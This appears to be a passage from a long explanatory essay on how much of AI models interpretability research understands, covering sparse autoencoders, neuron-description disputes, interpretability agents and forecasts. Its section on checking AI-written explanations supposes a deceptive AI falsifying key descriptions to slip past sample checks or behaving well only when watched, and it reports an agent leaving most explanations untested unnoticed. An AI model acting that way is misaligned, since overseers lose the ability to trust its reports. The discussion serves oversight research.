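The simplest way to measure how much of a model is understood is to divide the number of neurons or features researchers have explained by the total. The total is easy to find for neurons, but nobody knows how many features a large model has. This measure also gives every part the same weight and leaves out how the parts work together.

Researchers can also test their descriptions of neurons. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, someone who has only that description should be able to predict which passages will activate it. Good predictions show that the description is accurate, but not that the neuron affects the model's answers.

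A more demanding measure replaces part of the model with the researchers' account of it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when researchers set the activations in one layer to zero. They then rebuild those activations from the features they have found, put the rebuilt version back into the model, and get a loss of 2.4. The features have recovered

(10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 95%

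of the lost performance. That looks like near-complete understanding. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts on interpretability, explains why it may be nothing of the kind. Researchers might destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its output very much, because the remaining 5% could still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. The same change in output probably hides more damage in GPT-4 than in the much smaller GPT-2.

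Converting the loss into computing power makes the damage easier to see. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, as in the earlier example of a scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.4 to 2.0 takes about 38 times as much computing power. The model with the rebuilt activations is therefore only as good as one trained with less than 3% of the original computing power, even though the features recovered 95% of the lost performance. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 running on the rebuilt activations did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

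### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most counts of features come from sparse autoencoders. Researchers make one in five steps:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one point in the network. Each record is a list of numbers, *x*.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, with one number for each possible feature. A zero means that the feature is absent. In symbols, f = max(0, Wx + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants.
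3. A decoder rebuilds the activations. It multiplies each number in *f* by that feature's direction, *d*, and adds up the results: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where c is another list of constants.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).
5. People, or more often another AI model, read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a description of it.

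The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. The number λ sets how strong this penalty is.

Take a layer with only two neurons, whose activations are 3 and 4, and an autoencoder with three features. "France" has the direction (1, 0), "food" has (0, 1), and "French food" has (0.6, 0.8). The constants in the decoder are zero and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could describe the activations in several ways:

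| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| France 3, food 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| French food 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French food 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The second and third descriptions would be equally good without the penalty, which favours the one that uses a single feature. The penalty also pushes that feature's value slightly too low, because lowering the value a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. If λ were 10, using no features at all would give the lowest total of error and penalty.

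The results therefore depend partly on how long researchers make the list *f* and how heavily they penalise active features. An autoencoder with room for a million features can't find 30 million, and one with more room may split "French food" into separate features for cheese, soup and pastry. Even if the model has a definite number of features, no setting gives that number.

### Thirty million features out of a billion

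Anthropic used autoencoders to find some subtle features. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent" and another for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively.

Amodei's 3% comes from dividing the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet by a guessed total of one billion. If the total were ten billion, the share would be 0.3%.

Three percent of the features can account for much more than 3% of the model's activity, because some features appear constantly and others almost never. Suppose their frequencies follow the pattern that words in a language roughly follow, with the second most common feature appearing half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common 30 million out of a billion would then account for about 84% of all appearances, so by this measure researchers would have described most of the model's activity. But the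 missing features would all be rare, and they would probably include those that matter only in unusual and dangerous situations.

A model doesn't necessarily use every feature that researchers have named. Researchers can check by changing a feature and seeing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that this one feature affects what the model writes, but much weaker evidence about the other 30 million features, and it doesn't explain how features combine to produce an answer.

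### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, diagrams that show how features lead to a particular answer. To draw one, they first train a substitute for parts of the model to do roughly the same calculations with sparse features. They run a prompt through it and list the active features. For each pair, they calculate how much the earlier feature directly raises or lowers the later one. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its connection to "Austin" has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 6 to "Austin". They then remove the small contributions and group similar features.

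The graph for the question about Dallas and its state capital includes the route through "Texas" that Amodei described, but also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model seems to reach the answer in two steps while also relying on a simple association between the two cities.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it. They replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been active without affecting the answer, the model would still have said "Austin". According to Amodei, researchers have also found by studying circuits that a model plans rhymes in advance when it writes poetry and uses some of the same concepts in different languages.

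The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of their prompts. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they understood, because they chose the prompts, mostly short ones, and judged for themselves which graphs were satisfying. Even a good graph captures only part of what the model does with a prompt, and it may not apply to other prompts. The graphs also show what information the attention mechanism moves from one word to another, but not the important step of how it selects those words.

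Arora and colleagues have since traced how a model's ordinary neurons answer the same kind of question, going from city to state to capital. Using the model's own neurons removes one source of error, because a substitute for the model might calculate the answer differently.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A good measure of understanding should give a low score when there is nothing to understand. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies whose parameters were replaced with random numbers. The random copies are useless for predicting text.

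The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and another language model wrote a description of each feature. The model then read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words had activated the feature. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was narrower for larger models, so the problem may persist as models grow.

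The test could still detect a complete lack of structure. When Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random noise for every word, so that the same word never looked the same twice, the scores fell close to chance. A network with random parameters scores higher because it puts a given word, such as "Tuesday", through the same meaningless calculations every time, which produces a pattern the autoencoder can find. The description "responds to the word Tuesday" is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

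The important difference was that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while the features of random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. A feature for hesitation is therefore less likely to be an artefact than a feature for a single word. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare their sparse autoencoder results with those from random networks and to measure how abstract the features are, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

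A neuroscience experiment showed the same danger. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity in its brain. The analysis had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for false alarms. If a scan covers 8,000 regions and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about eight will appear active by chance alone. In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even some tests that intervene in a network, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

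These checks undermine claims based only on the number of features or on how well a description fits. They weaken the Dallas result less. A random network has not learned any state capitals, so no change to its features would reliably switch its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

### The dispute over single neurons

The debate in autumn 2026 was about neurons, which researchers can study without training an autoencoder. In 2023, Nick Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used AI to describe a language model's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Three years later, Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model, was much higher. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By this estimate, roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

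Part of the change comes from better tools and newer models, and the rest from a different view of what counts as one job. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common, according to *Media Monitor*. During training, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls this kind of growth "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most of the neurons that still look mixed.

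However, links between two things are easy to find after the fact. Cats and cars, for example, also both have paired eyes or headlights, and both are common in photographs. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on judgements about how to treat weak activations and what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting by poles is also generous, because a neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two successes.

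Predictions are harder to fudge than explanations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper whose authors include Cammarata, tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Another model, given only that description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate how active the neuron would be on each word. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions even helped them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text.)

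These are meaningful tests, especially the last, which used new text. But random text is an easy comparison for many neurons. A passage about the Titanic is much easier to distinguish from a recipe than from a passage about the Lusitania. The descriptions also work best for a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, but a rare failure could involve weaker ones.

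Shone and Dunlap (2026), who are outside Goodfire, found further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron helps produce the word "John", which appears in the name of the software, John the Ripper, and in the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

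That figure counts moments at which a neuron is active, not neurons with a single job, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. But it weakens one of the main reasons for giving up on neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The fact is spread across those neurons, but people can still read most of them because they stand for related concepts.

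Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines whether such neurons are useful for safety. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits Google DeepMind's experience with probes. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into models. The most valuable result is that most of the tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, appear to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who tested only the model's answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. This diagnosis is useful, and it didn't require explaining the whole model.

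### How many neurons a single word needs

Even if most neurons are easy to describe, a person would have to combine a great many descriptions. Tigges and colleagues tried to reduce the number by keeping only the strongest activations. Their model is a "mixture of experts", which divides many of its neurons into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations within the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

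Under the same scaling law as before, a 2.9% rise would make the model about as good as one trained with 56% of the computing power. The 92.2% leaves out one expert that handles every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). If researchers rank all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, it needs 12%.

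inneratom-ai ran similar tests on 23 open models to see what happens as models grow. Each test measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In "dense" models, which use all their neurons for every token, the results were:

| Model family | Size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
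| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed still rises, because the total grows faster than the share falls. At one second per needed neuron, a person would take about four hours to go through a single token in the smallest model and more than three days, without a break, in the largest.

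This makes complete understanding look very far off for an unaided person. It is less discouraging for diagnosis, because the test requires a model to predict every kind of text nearly as well as before, while a single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. The test also doesn't show whether 90% of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

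The essay's critics mostly object to what people took it to mean. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Chris Potts was not convinced either. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

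Describing the parts of a system is different from explaining what they do together. Someone could list the jobs of 90% of a large company's employees and still have no idea why the company closed a factory. A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a model's answer depends on 100 neurons, and that each one has the same independent chance of being among those that researchers understand:

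| Share of neurons understood | Chance that all 100 are understood |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If each answer depended on 100 neurons and researchers understood 90% of neurons, they would have every part of the explanation for only about one answer in 38,000. Hilton arrived at 0.01% in a different way. This calculation is too strict because an explanation with a few gaps can still be useful, but also too lenient because knowing what all 100 neurons respond to doesn't explain how they interact. Still, it shows how researchers could understand most individual neurons but very few whole mechanisms. It also shows that understanding the last few per cent of neurons would make a large difference. In the samples that Cammarata studied most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when strongly active. If that held for whole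 models, researchers could explain many more mechanisms.

Hilton's figure of 0.01% is also easy to defend by ARC's own standard, and may even be too high. That standard requires an explanation complete enough to calculate how often a network will fail. ARC has yet to match ordinary sampling on a trained network of 432 parameters, while 0.01% of a trillion-parameter model is 100 million parameters.

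For safety, developers need more than a list of neurons, but they don't need a complete account of a model to catch a lie. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field set out to explain problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations and to anticipate it in future models. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not do either. testingthewaters also notes that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

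Goodfire also has a financial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake is a reason to give more weight to the results from Arora and colleagues and from Shone and Dunlap.

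### Which figures are measurements

Yudkowsky and Soares's figures compare the effort that goes into interpretability with the effort that goes into making AI more capable. They can be confused with estimates of understanding, since one of them is also 0.01%, but a field's funding doesn't show how much it has explained.

| Figure | What it describes | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion (Amodei) | A count divided by a guess |
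| About 25% | Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | A count based on the researchers' own judgement |
| About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job (Cammarata) | A preliminary estimate that depends on thresholds |
| 95% | Accuracy in telling activating passages from random text (Tigges and colleagues) | Measured in one open model |
| 1% or less | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts (Shone and Dunlap) | Measured, though "unrelated" requires judgement |
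| Less than 0.01% | Inner workings of top models that people understand (Hilton) | A guess, with no published calculation in *Media Monitor* |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | People and funding in interpretability, relative to capability work (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Guesses |

The most reliable figures describe small parts of open models, while the figures for whole frontier models are guesses. None of these figures measures what diagnostic understanding depends on most, the share of a model's serious problems that researchers would find by looking inside it.

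## Whether AI can explain AI to people

AI now helps to build its own successors, and Amodei thinks this is the main reason its abilities have recently grown so fast. If AI can also explain how AI works, understanding should speed up too, but AI may still surpass people first. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need ten years to reach diagnostic understanding and AI needs three to surpass people. If AI makes both kinds of work five times faster, understanding takes two years and surpassing people takes about seven months. Understanding would come first only if AI sped up interpretability more than 3.3 times as much as it sped up the growth of AI's abilities.

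### From GPT-4's guesses to cheap descriptions

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to propose and test explanations of what happens inside AI models. It usually works as a loop:

1. An AI looks at evidence about one part of a network, such as the passages that activate a neuron, and proposes what the part does.
2. It uses this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, or the effect of changing the neuron.
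3. A program compares the prediction with what actually happens and gives the explanation a score.
4. If the score is poor, the AI revises its explanation and tries again.

The best-known early version is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from a project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2, then used only that explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage. Each explanation was scored by how closely the guesses followed the real activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on "The Titanic sank in 1912" are 0, 9, 3, 0 and 3, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 10, 5, 0 and 0 from the explanation "responds to ships". The correlation between the two lists is 0.91, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

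Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Even a high score could mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron responded to everything that fitted GPT-4's explanation of it and to nothing else, and found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations. OpenAI had warned that its explanations only described correlations, which might not hold on unfamiliar kinds of text.

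OpenAI expected the explanations to improve as AI did, and they have. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. When a neuron was switched off, using its description in its place repaired most of the damage. Descriptions have also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At that price, describing a billion features would cost about $870,000. A frontier model's features would probably cost more to describe, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

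### Agents that run their own experiments

Researchers have also begun to ask AI agents to explain whole circuits, not just single neurons. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small networks. Each network had learned to follow a known program, so the researchers knew what every important component did.

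One of these networks reads a row of letters and, at each position, outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For the letters c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component marks each "x", and another averages the marks. The agent knew which components mattered, but not what they did or what the network was for. It might guess that the first component detects "x" and test this by replacing that component's activation on "x" with its activation on another letter. If the guess is right, all three outputs should become 0. If the test contradicted a guess, the agent made another, up to three per component.

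Khan and colleagues also gave three of the agents ten components from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that are involved in adding three numbers:

| Model running the agent | Component types identified | Network tasks identified | Code that ran without errors | Llama components explained correctly / partly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
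| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 / 2 / 7 |

Gemini was best at working out what the small networks were for, but explained only one of the ten Llama components correctly. It often mistook signals that correlated with the right answer for causes of it. Success on small, tidy networks is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's success on a real one, though ten components are too few to rank the models.

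The agents were much better at proposing explanations than at testing them. In the sample Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the explanations these three models proposed almost always followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests were weaker. Newer models write much better code and may already avoid some of these failures, though better coding won't necessarily help an agent choose the right test.

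An agent can also explain a circuit without testing its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It tested its explanation by changing something inside the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many of the tasks as the more structured agent did, so grading only the final answers would not have revealed that 16 of the 31 explanations were untested.

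In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they compared an agent with human experts. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied six circuits that people had already explained in published papers. It ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the experts'. But it did about as well when it had to explain a fixed set of results in one go.

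Claude may also have memorized some of the answers. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit directly, it listed the components and their jobs from memory. During the experiments, it had never mentioned that it had this information. Its performance fell when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone.

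The experts' answers had problems too. One paper had described an attention head, a component that moves information between words, as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages and found that the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. So when the agent disagreed with the experts, it may sometimes have been right.

Companies already sell this kind of work. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam described his company's research agent, Silico, as part of an effort to build "AIs that can debug other AIs". A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers five to ten experiments a week, which the agent runs on its own while a person supervises. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the work, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting explanations are right.

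OpenAI, Haklay and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues each used an AI to explain a far less capable network. GPT-4 studied GPT-2, and Claude studied models with at most eight billion parameters. To understand a frontier model before anyone builds a better one, developers would need an AI to explain a model about as capable as itself, or more capable.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

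Developers want to look inside AI partly because they can't be sure it is trustworthy. If they get their explanations from another AI, they have to decide whether to trust that one too. It might make honest mistakes, or it might describe a dangerous feature as harmless, perhaps because it is a copy of the model under study and shares its hidden goals.

The usual reply is that people can check an explanation they could never have found. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Some explanations of AI can be checked this way. Anthropic's test of the Texas features changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The test would have been just as convincing if a dishonest AI had suggested it, as long as people ran it themselves. Similarly, Haklay and colleagues needed only 150 passages to cast doubt on a published description.

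The reply is much weaker when the explanation covers a whole model. People can test each claim an AI makes, but these tests may not reveal what it left out. An AI could accurately explain how a model answers geography questions but omit the mechanism that makes the model lie. Running the explanation in place of the model can reveal some omissions, but it can miss a mechanism that matters only in rare cases.

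There would also be too many explanations for people to check. At one minute each, a billion descriptions would take a person more than 8,000 years of full-time work. People could check a random sample instead. If a careless AI got 1% of the descriptions wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if a deceptive AI had falsified only the 100 descriptions that mattered most, the same sample would have about a 0.003% chance of including any of them.

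Khan and colleagues' results also count against the idea that checking explanations is easier than producing them. Their agents rarely struggled to come up with a plausible explanation, but often failed to test it properly. Checking a correct explanation may still be easier than finding one. The danger is that AI will produce plausible explanations much faster than anyone can test them.

Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but they may share the first one's mistakes. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare their agent's explanations with the published ones, but GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit that Claude knew. The two models came from different companies, but both had probably learned from the same papers. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried to reduce the problem by using judges from three families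 of models and confirming the main findings with human participants. It compared several ways of producing hypotheses about how AI agents behave. The hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries were rated the most helpful and clear, but only 21% of them passed a test of whether they were understandable and useful for prediction, the lowest share of any method.

Experiments are a better check on an explanation than opinions are. Haklay and colleagues proposed one that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this test, the AI agent grouped the heads better than chance on all five circuits tested, but on average worse than human experts did. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ties each hypothesis to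 specific tests and records the results, so that people can see which claims it tested and how.

People can use an AI's explanations without trusting the AI if they can check each explanation's predictions with an experiment they control. This kind of checking works well for a claim such as "these features make the model say Austin", but badly for "this model has no dangerous goals", which is the claim developers would most like to check.

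### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even a correct explanation has limited use if nobody can understand it. The best test so far of whether people can learn from AI comes from chess, where machines have been superhuman for decades. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach top players ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

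They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at each step, where *z* is the list of activations and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A direction that meets this condition points towards something that the preferred continuation has more of. Many directions do, so the researchers favoured those that involved few neurons.

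The researchers then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which had to improve on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

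Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

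Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The world's best players can miss this idea, but it takes only a few sentences to explain, so people can understand at least some superhuman ideas.

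Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, and one of them accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The filters selected concepts that were likely to be teachable, so the results are weak evidence about whether people could learn AlphaZero's other concepts. The grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts, but not how its network works out a move.

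Research on another chess network suggests that the rest may be harder. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strongest play. The deeper layers may encode concepts that people don't have, or familiar concepts in a form the researchers' method couldn't detect.

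### When an explanation is beyond people

Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports a warning from Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, that computers will probably soon find solutions physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because he thinks the whole point of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

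Explanations by AI would help most when a solution is long but each step is simple. Mathematicians already understand many proofs this way, one lemma at a time. Explanations would help less if the pieces made sense only together, or if there were millions of them. People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it, because a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof that no person has read.

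*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, who worked at a leading AI company, raised a more worrying possibility. Asked which milestones would matter, the researcher named AI that achieves things in ways "simply beyond our comprehension". People wouldn't understand such an AI even if it did its best to explain itself, just as a 10-year-old couldn't understand how today's language models work.

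The comparison leaves some room for hope. Most 10-year-olds can't follow such an explanation because they haven't learned the mathematics, and some of them will understand it by 25. If people are in the same position, they need time and good teaching, but AI may advance faster than they can learn. Some explanations may also require a person to keep so much in mind at once that no amount of study would help. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model could only be explained that way. The interview was with one researcher, who was describing a possible milestone and not claiming that AI had reached it.

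### Whose understanding counts

If a few specialists can explain a model, then someone understands it, even if no single person knows everything about it. That would be enough to say that people understand AI, provided other experts can test the explanation. The specialists' understanding would be much less useful for oversight if they all worked for the company that built the model and kept their findings secret.

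People could also **understand a model with AI's help**. AI might find the mechanism, run most of the experiments and write the explanation. This should still count as understanding, because needing a telescope to see a galaxy doesn't make scientists understand it any less. A fair test would be to give people the explanation, take away the AI that wrote it, and ask them to predict what the model will do in new situations or after a change to its internals. The grandmasters took a similar test when they solved new puzzles without AlphaZero. If people pass the test, they understand at least part of the model.

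The hardest case is a model that only AI understands. Some researchers already measure how well AI understands a model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a system that designs small predictive models for other AI systems to use. It scores each design by whether a language model can read its description and correctly answer questions about its behaviour, with no person involved. A high score could mean that an AI can use the model more reliably, but it doesn't show that a person could.

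An AI that understood another AI could warn people about problems and suggest tests even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. But they would then have to judge it by how often its warnings had been right. That would be behavioural evaluation of the explaining AI, with the same risk that it behaves well only when it expects a check. If this is the only kind of understanding available when AI surpasses people, AI will have surpassed them before they understood how it works.

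## How likely it is that ability comes first

Whether ability comes first depends on when AI will surpass people in most kinds of thinking and when people will understand how it works, and both dates are uncertain. Diagnostic understanding in 2035 would come before ability if AI surpasses people in 2045, but after it if AI does so in 2030. Many people have forecast when AI will surpass humans, but very few have forecast when anyone will understand it.

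### What forecasts of understanding exist

The most useful survey, now three years old, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Of these, 912 judged how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is a good one. Only 20% put the chance above 50%, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10–40% chance.

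A similar question about 2043 got a more hopeful answer. The median respondent saw an "even chance" (40–60%) that people could trust at least some state-of-the-art systems to explain their actions accurately. But the 2028 question was about typical systems, while one unusually transparent system would be enough for a yes in 2043. A respondent could therefore have given both answers without expecting any progress between 2028 and 2043.

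Both questions are about AI explaining itself to users, which is not quite diagnostic or complete understanding. A model's explanation for turning down a loan might be correct even if the model has a serious fault that nobody has found. Researchers might also have excellent diagnostic tools that users never see.

The survey gave even odds of trustworthy explanations in 2043 and of AI that beats people at every task by 2047. That four-year gap means little, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents who estimated the chance that AI would beat people at every task by a given year implied a median wait of 34 years, while the median was 17 years among those who named the year by which the chance would reach a given level.

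The respondents also greatly underestimated how soon AI would gain at least one kind of ability. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. This doesn't show whether they also underestimated how soon people will understand how AI works.

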